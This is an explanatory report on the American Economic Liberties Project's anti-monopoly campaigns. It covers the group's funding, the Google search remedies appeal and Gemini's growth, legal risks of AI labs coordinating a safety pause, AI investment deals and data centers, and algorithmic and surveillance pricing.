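# American Economic Liberties Project: anti-monopoly campaigning on AI and Big Tech

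## The organization, its funding and its theory of corporate power

The American Economic Liberties Project (Economic Liberties) is a non-profit advocacy group in Washington, D.C. It campaigns for tougher enforcement of antitrust law, which restrains monopolies and agreements among competitors, and for new state and federal laws against concentrated corporate power. Besides technology, it works on airlines, health care, utilities, concert tickets and college sports. Much of its work on AI grew out of older fights, especially with Google.

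Economic Liberties grew out of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank run by the former journalist Barry Lynn that did much to revive American interest in monopoly. Sarah Miller, the institute's deputy director, left to launch the new group in February 2020. In *Open Markets Congratulates American Economic Liberties Project on Its Launch*, Lynn said that his institute had supported the group's development and that he expected it to run "tough campaigns against powerful corporations". On its page *Our Story*, Economic Liberties similarly describes its purpose as turning the movement's intellectual victories into policy changes.

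Miller ran the group until early March 2023, then went to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. She served there as senior adviser to the chair, Lina Khan, and as chief of staff, and returned to the group as a board member in February 2025 (*Economic Liberties Welcomes Founder Sarah Miller*, 2025). The board first replaced her with Faiz Shakir, who had managed Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, as interim director (*Economic Liberties Board of Directors Names Faiz Shakir Interim Executive Director*, 2023). Nidhi Hegde, a former chief operating officer of Open Markets who had helped set up Economic Liberties, took over as interim director in February 2024. The board made her permanent on January 14, 2025 (*Economic Liberties Board of Directors Names Nidhi Hegde Executive Director*, 2025), and the staff page still listed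 her in May 2026. An undated notice, *Executive Director*, advertises the post and may belong to the search that ended with her appointment.

Four staff members do most of the group's public talking about technology. Matt Stoller, the director of research, wrote *Goliath*, a history of American fights over monopoly. Pat Garofalo directs state and local policy, Lee Hepner is a California antitrust lawyer and the group's senior counsel, and Laurel Kilgour manages research. Alvaro Bedoya, an FTC commissioner from May 2022 until he resigned in June 2025, is a senior adviser. Four more people from Khan's FTC and one from the Justice Department joined in February 2025 (*Economic Liberties Announces New Senior Fellows With Experience at FTC and DOJ*, 2025). They included Hannah Garden-Monheit, who had run the FTC's policy planning office, and Katherine Van Dyck, who had worked for Economic Liberties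 before she joined the agency. These former officials know how an agency builds a case. They also made much of the record that the group now defends, so when it praises Khan's FTC, it is partly praising the work of its own people.

### Who pays for it

Economic Liberties is funded by foundations and individuals and takes no money from corporations. The Hewlett Foundation, which grew from the Hewlett-Packard computer fortune, gave it $800,000 in October 2024 for twelve months, according to the foundation's grant page, *American Economic Liberties Project*. Hewlett had given it $150,000 in March 2023, also for twelve months. The Ford Foundation gave $25,000 for the year from April 2024, under the title *General support to challenge monopoly power over markets and society*. All three grants were for general support, so the group could spend the money as it saw fit.

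The evidence of funding from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, comes from a hostile source. Pinpoint Policy Institute's *American Economic Liberties Project* (2025) calls the network one of the group's largest funders and notes that Hegde once worked there. Citing filings, it says Economic Liberties has received "millions" from foundations including George Soros's Foundation to Promote Open Society, Ford, Hewlett and the Sandler Foundation, but it gives no amount for any one of them. Soros's philanthropy once had a closer tie to the group through Laleh Ispahani, who joined its board in May 2020 while managing director of Open Society-U.S. The group announced her appointment in *Economic Liberties Launches New Website and Welcomes Nine New Members* (2020).

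Pinpoint argues that a group opposed to concentrated economic power depends on concentrated wealth for its funding. This criticism is partly mistaken. Antitrust is about power in a market, and a foundation does not gain that power by giving money away. The ban on corporate money also keeps Google or Amazon from using a grant to soften the group's positions. But Economic Liberties seeks more than antitrust. The mission statement at the foot of its press releases calls for wealth to be "broadly distributed to support equitable political power", and relying on a few very large fortunes, at least two of them from technology, is in real tension with that goal. Pinpoint shows no case in which a funder changed the group's position. General support gives a donor less influence than a grant for a named project would, but an $800,000 grant that runs out after twelve months still gives the group a reason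 to keep the donor happy.

### The neo-Brandeisian movement and the law it works with

Economic Liberties belongs to the neo-Brandeisian movement, a school of antitrust thought named after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939. Neo-Brandeisians believe concentrated private power can harm democracy as well as raise prices. Their opponents defend the consumer welfare standard, which judges conduct by its effect on consumers, chiefly through price, output and quality. Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, argued for that standard in the 1960s and 1970s, and American courts largely adopted it.

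The two views differ most clearly over free products. Nobody pays to use a search engine or a basic chatbot, so a plaintiff who argues from consumer welfare has to show that quality fell or that something better never reached the market. A neo-Brandeisian would also count harm to the publisher who depends on one company for readers and to the start-up that can reach users only through a rival's phone.

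In court, though, Economic Liberties often argues in its opponents' terms. Eighteen professors, in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Law & Economics Scholars Amicus to US District Court*, urged the judge in the government's search monopoly case against Google to choose a remedy that promotes consumer welfare. When Economic Liberties asked for much harsher remedies in the same case, in *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026), Van Dyck complained that monopoly leaves consumers with more ads, fewer choices and worse products, which Bork could have accepted as a harm. This approach is sensible because judges work from precedents that Bork's school shaped, but a victory in such a case would not settle whether the broader neo-Brandeisian view is right.

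Three federal statutes matter most for the group's campaigns:

- **The Sherman Act (1890).** Section 1 bans agreements that restrain trade. Section 2 bans monopolization. It is legal to have a monopoly; the offense lies in gaining or keeping one by shutting rivals out. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* quotes part of the test: conduct "reasonably capable of creating, enlarging or prolonging monopoly power".
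- **The Clayton Act (1914).** It forbids mergers whose effect may be to lessen competition substantially or to tend to create a monopoly. The word "may" carries a lot of weight, since enforcers can sue before any harm has happened.
- **The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (1976).** It requires premerger notification. Companies that plan a deal above a certain size must report it to the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days, before they close it.

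A court that finds a violation can order a structural remedy, which changes what the company owns, for example through a forced sale, or a conduct remedy, which forbids or requires certain behavior. Economic Liberties wants both for Google, which would have to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying device and browser makers to make its product the default. Some of the group's allies would go further with AI. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* proposes structural separation, a rule against owning several stages of one supply chain. Such a rule could bar cloud computing companies from the market for foundation models, the general-purpose systems underneath products like ChatGPT.

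### Governing AI through market structure

Probably the closest thing to a theory of AI in the group's own writing is the *Amicus Brief* (2026) it filed in the Google appeal. (An amicus brief is a legal argument from someone who is not a party to the case.) Its reasoning runs like this:

1. Defaults bring users. Google paid to be the search engine that people meet first, in browsers, on phone home screens and in voice assistants.
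2. Users bring scale. Their queries are the raw material for a better search engine, and the trial judge found that rivals could not match Google's supply of them.
3. Scale carries over into AI. Google grounds its AI products in its search index and uses the same machinery of payments to place them in front of people.
4. Generative AI will therefore not unseat Google by itself. The judge hoped that it would discipline the search monopoly; Economic Liberties replies that the monopoly disciplines AI.

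The brief concerns one company and one court order. This report infers two broader claims about governing AI from the group's campaigns and mission. The first is that whoever owns the inputs (chips, data centers, data) and the routes to users also decides what AI costs them, what it collects about them, and whose work it sends them to. The second is that a government that wants a say in those decisions should start with market structure, because conduct rules are hard to enforce against a company everyone depends on.

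The group's allies say this more directly. In *Competition policy, rigorously applied to AI, will ensure AI benefits the public*, the Open Markets Institute warns that corporations positioned to dominate many levels of the AI supply chain will control the next era of technological change. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), two law professors, argue for an antimonopoly approach on the grounds that several layers of that chain are highly concentrated and that an unregulated AI oligopoly would cause economic, political and national-security harm.

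Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* argues that several years of investigations have not shown lasting market power or harm to competition in AI. But Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points to TSMC's near monopoly over advanced semiconductors and ASML's over the machines that print them. The skeptics seem to have the stronger argument on models but the weaker one on hardware. The Google brief's argument can hold even if they are right about models, because it concerns who reaches users, and a company can control access to users even where good models are plentiful.

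A harder problem for the theory is whether companies in a more competitive market would use AI any better. Stucke argues in *AI, Antitrust and Privacy* that more competition can make things worse when companies earn their money from surveillance and manipulation, because rivals then compete at both. Three smaller Googles might collect as much data about their users as one large one. Economic Liberties seems to accept at least some of this, since it also campaigns for laws that ban particular uses of personal data. It therefore doesn't fit the caricature of the movement in Noahpinion's *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*, which calls Lynn "monomaniacally obsessed with monopoly power".

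### Racing, and the trouble with agreeing to stop

Stucke's argument has a counterpart in AI safety. Companies building the most capable AI systems fear losing to rivals that spend less time on safety. If they are right, more competitors could make the race faster, and antitrust law may stop the existing companies from agreeing to slow down.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a textbook example. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a coordinated pause takes this form, because rivals agree to stop developing and releasing products. A safety justification might not help under the rule of reason either. When an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive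 bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

The legal risk of a pause depends heavily on its design. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to trust that the others will stop. If they all sign a formal pact, they risk per se condemnation. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A plaintiff would use the same commitments, notices, verification and penalties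 that keep companies to a pause as evidence of a conspiracy, for which a losing defendant pays treble damages.

Existing exemptions do not reach this far. Felstead notes that the federal statute protecting joint research excludes agreements to restrict output, and that in December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Khan chaired the FTC at the time, and Miller was on her senior staff. The agencies said the guidelines were out of date, a reason unrelated to AI. Felstead would like them reissued with protection for safety research. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines.

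In June 2026 an institute within Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published an essay saying that Anthropic expected it would slow or pause AI development if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably the same day, though Altman said the work could begin without an exemption.

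The lawsuit came six days later. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four subscribers sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, arguing that the companies had agreed to progress more slowly than competition would dictate, which made paid subscriptions less valuable. It is doubtful that four public statements amount to an agreement. Still, the suit shows that the legal exposure Felstead described in June was real enough for someone to sue over. The suit also mixes the two schools of antitrust. The claim about subscriptions is purely a consumer welfare argument, while the plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, objected to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" among powerful companies, which is much closer to Brandeis's view.

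Other critics focused on who would gain. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported the worry that a slowdown among the leaders would consolidate their power just as others were trying to catch up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed their own way to structure safety talks. Neither Economic Liberties nor Stoller is known to have replied publicly.

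The group's theory suggests a possible reply, though this too is inference. A pact among the leading labs would let the companies that neo-Brandeisians least want to have such power set the pace of a major technology, which a law would not do. Felstead makes the same distinction from the safety side: if Congress required developers to stop at set danger thresholds, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Economic Liberties does not object in principle to governments slowing the industry down, and in July 2026 it applauded New York's pause on new hyperscale data centers. Antitrust therefore conflicts with a pause only as long as no such law exists. Felstead saw no sign in June that one was coming, and President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation.

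Whether the group's program would speed up the race depends on which part of the market it opens. A ban on default payments would help Google's rivals reach users but wouldn't give them more chips. A rule separating cloud companies from model developers might even slow some labs down by cutting them off from their richest backers. More developers at the frontier would make a pause harder to arrange, because each one would have to join it and submit to verification. In September the leaders of four labs could answer one another within a day, which would have been much harder with twenty.

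## Campaigns over who controls AI markets: Google, AI deals, chips and data centers

Economic Liberties now wants the Google search case to shape the chatbot market, which is newer than the case. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020, and a second group of states brought its own suit. Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington tried both suits together in 2023. On August 5, 2024, he ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. Economic Liberties had writers follow the proceedings every day and published near-daily reports.

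### The two Google rulings

Google already handled 80% of American search queries in 2009. Mehta objected to the contracts Google used to protect that position, not to the position itself. Google paid device makers, browser makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the exclusive default, spending more than $26 billion in 2021 alone. According to Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, half of all American queries ran through the browsers and phone screens these contracts covered, and another fifth came through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves. By 2020 Google's share was almost 90%. Its nearest rival, Microsoft's Bing, had 6%, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026).

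The contracts harmed Google's rivals by depriving them of search queries and the data they provide. The ad revenue from those queries also helped Google pay for the next round of contracts. Of 3.7 million distinct phrases that people typed into Google or Bing over one week, 93% were entered only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing, so for most phrases Bing had no searches it could use to improve its results.

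AI hardly came up in the 2024 decision. Tech Policy Press counted two mentions of ChatGPT in 286 pages. When Mehta took up remedies a year later, the first witness presented generative AI as a threat to search engines, and much of the argument was about whether Google would extend its dominance into AI.

In his ruling of September 2, 2025, Mehta barred Google from signing exclusive distribution contracts for search and the Gemini app, and from tying payments to placements that last more than a year. The order, which runs for six years, also requires Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on user behavior, and to supply them with search results and ads (syndication) while they build their own systems. AI companies that plan to compete with search engines can qualify.

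Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. He also refused to ban default payments, even though he accepted the case for a ban, writing that it "would pry open the market to competition". He worried that Apple and the other companies Google pays would probably keep it as the default anyway, because it was the best search engine, and that Google would save tens of billions of dollars. Any company that switched would earn less, which could cripple small browser makers and raise phone prices. Heavy investment in AI companies also gave him "hope" that Google would not simply outbid its rivals if better products appeared. He left himself room to revisit the ban later.

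### The August 2026 brief

Economic Liberties built its appeal brief around that word. The Supreme Court has told judges to resolve doubts about an antitrust remedy in the government's favor once the government has proved a violation. Economic Liberties argues that Mehta's hope about AI was such a doubt, and that he resolved it in favor of the company that broke the law. It also argues that he had found a market frozen for more than a decade, and that signs of a thaw from AI should have made him act faster to protect that market.

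The brief then argues that data sharing can help a rival build a better search engine but doesn't put that engine in front of people. Default placement does, and Google can still outbid anyone for it. Mehta had conceded that letting Google keep paying for placement would make the data remedies less effective. This is probably the strongest part of the brief, since it relies on the judge's own findings and requires no prediction about AI.

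Economic Liberties' final claim is that Google is repeating the strategy with Gemini. It points to the "enormous sums" that Google pays Samsung to make Gemini the default assistant on Galaxy phones, and to the January 2026 announcement that Gemini would power Apple's Siri. The Samsung deal fits the theory well, but the Apple deal fits it less well because Apple pays Google about $1 billion. The group replies that Google pays Apple an estimated $20 billion a year for search, so on balance Google "apparently subsidizes" Apple's use of its AI. That is possible, but the search payments predate the Siri deal by two decades, and their size does not show that they secured it.

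The brief therefore asks the appeals court to send the case back with instructions to ban the payments, keep the data remedies and consider strengthening them, and reconsider ordering Google to sell Chrome. In its press release, the group says the payment ban should cover AI products as well as search.

### Whether Gemini's growth shows exclusion

Economic Liberties' main evidence is that Gemini's share of the consumer chatbot market rose from 7% in December 2024 to nearly 30%, and that its app reached 950 million monthly users, close to ChatGPT's one billion. Gemini passed one billion monthly users within days of the filing.

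The growth is real, but the 7% starting figure appears to be OpenAI's estimate of the American market, which Mehta quoted, while the end point resembles global figures. Sensor Tower put Gemini at 27.7% of the world market in May 2026, with ChatGPT at 46.4%, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*. Gemini's share is smaller in the United States, at least on the web. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses Similarweb's traffic data, gives it 16.5% of October visits, against 62.9% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Claude. Claude's American visits had more than quadrupled in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the group's claim that Anthropic has retreated from the consumer market.

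Gemini's share of app use rose from 14.7% to 25.2% between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Apptopia figures reported by Fortune (2026), and most of that rise came before the Siri deal could have affected anyone. Its share of worldwide web traffic to chatbots rose from 5.7% to 24.4% in the year to February 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*. Payments to phone makers seem unlikely to explain much of that increase, because a default assistant on a Samsung phone does not send people to Gemini's website. Google also released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it was good enough that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red".

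None of this clears Google, which can have both a better product and an unfair advantage. Its search monopoly paid for much of the research behind Gemini, and it can promote Gemini on the most visited web page in the world without paying anyone. A payment ban would stop Google from buying distribution but not from using the distribution it already owns, which may be why the group keeps bringing up Chrome.

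### Google's case and the state of the appeal

Google (2026) maintains that it won the defaults by being better. Microsoft offered Apple all the ad revenue from searches if it made Bing the default, and an Apple executive testified that he would not have accepted at any price. When Firefox switched its default to Yahoo in 2014, users drifted back to Google, and Firefox eventually made Google its default again. On Windows computers, where Bing is the default, Google still has 80% of searches. The Justice Department answers that even the best search engine should not be allowed to lock its rivals out of the main route to users. The Apple executive was also comparing Google with a Bing that had lacked comparable data for years, so the contracts may have caused some of the gap in quality.

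Google's argument about causation is harder to dismiss. Mehta never found how much market share rivals would have gained without the illegal terms, and he rejected the plaintiffs' estimate as too speculative. Google concludes that he could only forbid the terms. It argues that forcing it to hand over data and results only lets other companies copy it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group that supports Google in the appeal, adds that Mehta required stronger evidence to ban payments than to order data sharing. Mehta thought no precedent required him to work out exactly how much of Google's scale came from the contracts. The department points to five pages of his findings on causation that Google does not contest.

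Google and the foundation also object to including AI companies, whose products were not part of the market at trial. The foundation argues that Google had no special advantage in chatbots because OpenAI had about 85% of that market. The same December 2024 estimate put Gemini at 7%, and Economic Liberties treats those shares as the starting point of a takeover by Google.

The group had fought over causation once before, in May 2025, when it urged Mehta to ignore Google's claim that a forced sale requires proof of a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. The group argued in *Economic Liberties Files Amicus Brief In Google Search Remedies Case* (2025) that the phrase rests on a passing mention in the 2001 Microsoft case, and that Supreme Court precedent requires judges to do whatever ends the monopoly. Mehta applied the test anyway and refused to order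 the sale because the plaintiffs had not met it. The full D.C. Circuit decided *Microsoft*, and a panel of three judges cannot overrule it, so the group needs a panel willing to read that passage narrowly. In *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, Melamed (2025) thought Mehta was right not to break up the company.

Economic Liberties described the government's cross-appeal as seeking both a payment ban and a sale of Chrome, but the department's October 21, 2026 brief asks only for the ban. Appeals courts seldom consider a remedy that only an outside group is requesting. They also usually consider only the evidence the trial judge had, and Gemini's growth in 2026 came after Judge Mehta's decision. The growth figures might be more useful if he ever revisits the ban.

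The American Antitrust Institute (2026) and the Open Markets Institute filed briefs asking for the same ban on payments. The states warned that without a ban Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The department argues more narrowly than the group that Mehta should have asked whether competition could return without a ban before he weighed the harm to Apple or Mozilla.

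It is too early to say that the existing remedies have failed. They took effect on February 3, 2026, but in May Google did not yet have to share any data, because the committee overseeing the process had not settled license terms, privacy safeguards or who counted as a competitor (MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026)). Economic Liberties' claim that six months of contract rules alone had not noticeably reduced Google's share of search is better supported. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear the appeal as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Economic Liberties expected a hearing in early 2027.

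In September 2026, a federal judge in Virginia who had found that Google illegally monopolized parts of the technology for placing ads on websites ordered the company to open up that technology but declined to break up the business. Federal enforcers had now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Cases against Amazon and Apple have yet to go to trial.

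### Deals that stop short of a merger

A large company can get a start-up's technology and people without buying the start-up. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, struck a $20 billion deal with Groq, which designs chips for running trained AI models. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders, while Groq remained a separate company.

This type of quasi-merger, called a reverse acqui-hire, takes advantage of a gap in premerger notification, which covers acquisitions of shares and assets. Hiring people does not count as acquiring an asset, and taking a non-exclusive license generally does not either. If neither company has to file, the waiting period never starts and the agencies may learn of the deal from the news. The government can still sue afterwards, because the Clayton Act also applies to acquisitions that did not have to be reported. However, it would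 first have to persuade a judge that a license and a set of job offers amounted to an acquisition, and by then the engineers would already be working for their new employer. After the Groq deal, senators wrote letters about it and the Justice Department opened an inquiry, neither of which was an action by Economic Liberties.

Large technology companies can also gain control over AI markets by investing in AI developers. Microsoft put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google did the same with Anthropic. All three also sold computing power to the companies they backed. In January 2024 the FTC opened a study of these partnerships. Economic Liberties, whose founder worked at the FTC at the time, issued a statement on the study.

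Microsoft replied that such partnerships create competition, and it has a point. OpenAI needed a great deal of computing power, and with Microsoft's help it became the first serious competitive threat to Google in years. The problem arises later, when the start-up has become its investor's rival but still depends on it for data centers. Regulators conducting a merger review at the time of the investment would have had trouble predicting that, which is a reason to study the deals as they develop, as the FTC set out to do.

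### Chips, cloud computing and data centers

Economic Liberties has done little of its own on chips. Coalitions wrote to the Justice Department and to state attorneys general about Nvidia in 2024, but the group is not listed as a signatory to either letter. It touches on cloud computing in its Google campaign, citing Anthropic's commitment to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips to argue that a supposed challenger to Google has become a customer. It does not ask the court to act on the cloud business.

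The group has done more on data centers. In November 2025 it published a brief on secret data center deals, and in September 2026 it supported a bill, the No Secrets for Data Centers Act. Developers often have local officials sign non-disclosure agreements before talks begin, so residents may not learn which company is coming, or what tax breaks, power and water it wants, until the terms are nearly final. Secrecy also weakens the officials' bargaining position, because they cannot find out what neighboring towns got for the same project.

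This campaign treats concentrated power as a problem for town councils as well as rival companies, which is a very neo-Brandeisian view. But it has little to do with market share. Disclosure might help a county get a better price for its water, but it wouldn't reduce the share of the world's computing power that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own.

### Whether AI markets are already competitive

Ryan Baasch, a White House official, objects that at least five frontier labs compete with one another. Judge Mehta's 2025 findings support this objection. He called the market for generative AI "highly competitive", with many new entrants, plenty of capital and constant competition over quality. ChatGPT's loss of a third of its market share in a year is further evidence of competition.

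Ramzanali and Thayer, two technology policy specialists who filed their own brief in the Google appeal, accept much of this. They describe the two "code reds", Google's after ChatGPT and OpenAI's after Gemini 3, as roughly how competition should work. Their complaint is about distribution and infrastructure, which a count of labs leaves out. Google can put an AI answer above its search results, as it did for more than 43% of searches in May 2026, and it designs its own chips and runs its own cloud.

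They cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 88% of the revenue from selling other companies access to AI models, with Google's share at 21% in December 2025. A 21% share is not a monopoly, but Google is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, and OpenAI has begun to use Google's cloud, so both of Google's main competitors now pay it for computing power. How much that matters depends on whether they could switch suppliers. OpenAI buys from several and could probably move its work elsewhere, but leaving would be much harder for Anthropic, which has committed $200 billion.

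## Campaigns against algorithmic price-fixing and surveillance pricing

Economic Liberties also campaigns against two practices, often confused, that involve the software ordinary businesses use to set prices. In algorithmic price-fixing, competitors hand their pricing to the same software and their prices rise together. In surveillance pricing, one seller uses personal data to charge each customer a different price, which requires no contact with rivals. Surveillance wages are the same practice applied to pay.

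Section 1 of the Sherman Act already bans price-fixing among competitors, so a plaintiff suing over shared pricing software mainly has to prove an agreement. A store that profiles its own customers to set prices is acting alone, so Section 1 doesn't apply. The group therefore looks mostly to the courts on shared software and to state legislatures on surveillance pricing.

### RealPage and the Atlantic City casinos

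RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Landlords supplied private data about their leases, and the software's recommendations drew on data from competing buildings. The Justice Department sued the company in 2024 and settled in 2025, so the government's case produced no ruling on whether the software broke the law. RealPage can keep selling the software but can't base its recommendations on competitors' current private data.

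States have meanwhile adopted their own rules. New York restricts the use of algorithms to set residential rents. California's Preventing Algorithmic Price Fixing Act, passed in 2025, extends beyond housing, and plaintiffs have already used it to sue gas stations over a program called Kalibrate, as Economic Liberties notes in *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot* (2026).

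The group wrote that statement about a lawsuit by hotel guests in Atlantic City. They allege that competing casino-hotels continuously sent their private room prices and occupancy figures to Rainmaker, a program owned by the software company Cendyn. Rainmaker combined the data and recommended a rate for each hotel, and the hotels accepted about 90% of its recommendations. Lawyers call this kind of arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Cendyn is the hub, its contracts with the hotels are the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels would be the rim. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the case in September 2024 because she saw no such agreement.

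On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit reversed her. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to let claims of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026) explains that the court considered the hotels' use of the software during the same period and a $15 to $60 rise in room rates while occupancy fell. Casinos normally want full rooms because guests gamble, so keeping rates high made sense only if each hotel expected the others not to undercut it. The court also credited allegations that the hotels knew their competitors used Cendyn, had struggled financially for years, and abruptly changed how they did business.

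The hotels had adopted Rainmaker at different times, but the court looked at their continued use of it (Alston & Bird, 2026). The hotels could also reject its recommendations, but the court said that competitors who agree on prices are fixing them even if they don't always stick to the agreement. It also mattered that Cendyn's rates went into each hotel's booking system automatically and that staff needed a special override to depart from them, according to Foley & Lardner's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel Casinos* (2026).

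The ruling does not establish that the hotels did anything wrong. As Morgan Lewis' *Casino Ruling Puts New Algorithmic Spin on Old Antitrust Law* (2026) points out, the court had to assume that the complaint was true, and the guests must still prove it with evidence. They need to find out how Rainmaker works, which the court did not expect them to know before seeing Cendyn's documents. They also need to show that the hotels had an understanding with one another and didn't just buy the same useful product. Van Dyck therefore went further than the court did by calling the ruling "a sharp rebuke of such brazen lawlessness" in a statement for Economic Liberties.

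In 2025, the Ninth Circuit had ruled for Las Vegas hotels that used the same software, and Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026) suggests that the Supreme Court might intervene. The two courts disagree less than the results imply, because the Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal and never alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to price another hotel's rooms.

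The law is unsettled on whether shared software can be illegal when it uses only public data. The Open Markets Institute argued in an amicus brief in the Atlantic City case that pooling private data isn't necessary and that centralizing the pricing decision is enough. The Third Circuit's ruling gives only limited help on this point because it put so much weight on private data. A vendor could probably reduce its legal risk by dropping the pooled data, but its customers' prices might still move together.

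### The 2025 report on surveillance prices and wages

*Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages* (Dubal and Teachout, 2025) is Economic Liberties' main statement on surveillance pricing. Economic Liberties published the report in February 2025 with twelve other organizations, including the AI Now Institute, the Open Markets Institute and the National Employment Law Project. The two individuals named as authors are Veena Dubal, who teaches law at the University of California, Irvine, and Zephyr Teachout, who teaches law at Fordham and sits on Economic Liberties' board.

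The report describes a process that starts with collecting data, such as purchases, location, debts or a worker's keystrokes. An algorithm looks for patterns and infers a person's "pain point", the most a customer would pay or the least a worker would accept. The company then sets the price or wage accordingly. Economists call this first-degree price discrimination. The report distinguishes it from second-degree discrimination, such as bulk discounts and repeat-purchase rewards, and from third-degree discrimination, such as discounts for students and other groups. It also distinguishes this personalized pricing from dynamic pricing, in which prices change from moment to moment, though companies can use the same tools for both.

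The report recommends that states ban the practice outright. A plaintiff would not have to show market power, harm to competition or a worse effect on a protected group, because the company holds the evidence. The ban would cover prices and fees, and would apply to both employees and independent contractors. It would exempt clearly disclosed discounts, cost-of-living adjustments and changes that reflect costs or market conditions. States could add narrow exceptions, such as one for a lender that uses a credit report, but the company would have to prove that an exception applied. Attorneys general and private individuals could both sue, and the law would set damages high enough to deter violations.

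Existing laws partly cover surveillance pricing. The ban on "unfair methods of competition" in the Federal Trade Commission Act may be the most flexible, but only the FTC can enforce it. Older laws against price discrimination mostly protect businesses that buy wholesale. Privacy laws often let people stop companies from sharing their data with each other, but not from using it in-house.

Consumer protection law is the most likely alternative, but courts have barely tested it. *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner* (Hepner, 2026), given to a Senate subcommittee in August, describes a suit in which seven California district attorneys alleged that Target's app raised prices, sometimes by $100, once a customer came near a store. Target settled, as did Farmers Insurance in a similar case, so neither case set a precedent. A pending suit against The Washington Post over subscription prices may set one. That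 suit arose from a New York law that requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm uses personal data to set a price.

The report is weakest on how common surveillance pricing is. It acknowledges that this is hard to measure, and some of its most striking examples, such as a shopper who pays more for diapers after searching for a divorce lawyer, are hypothetical. The FTC staff study it relies on examined companies that market pricing tools, not what shoppers paid. Eighteen months later, Hepner called the practice "near-ubiquitous" in consumer retail, particularly online, but gave no estimate of how many prices it affects.

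The evidence on wages is somewhat better. Uber and Lyft set pay by algorithm, and several studies found that gig workers received different pay for the same work. The claim that the companies use intimate data to find the lowest pay each worker will accept is still an inference.

### Who gains from individual prices

Suppose a product costs nothing to make and has two possible buyers, one who would pay $10 and one who would pay $6. If the seller charges everyone the same price, it earns $10 by charging $10 and $12 by charging $6. It therefore charges $6, and the first buyer pays $4 less than she would have been willing to. If the seller knows what each buyer would pay, it charges them $10 and $6 and earns $16. The same two people buy the product, but the $4 that the first buyer saved now goes to the seller.

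Now suppose the second buyer would pay only $4. Selling to both at $4 brings in $8, so the seller earns more by charging $10 and selling only to the first buyer. With individual prices, the seller charges $10 and $4 and earns $14. The second buyer gets the product, and the first is no worse off.

Economic Liberties is mainly worried about the $6 buyer's neighbor. Hepner argues that under a single price, customers who are careful with money, like the $6 buyer, hold prices down for everyone, and that individual prices end this protection.

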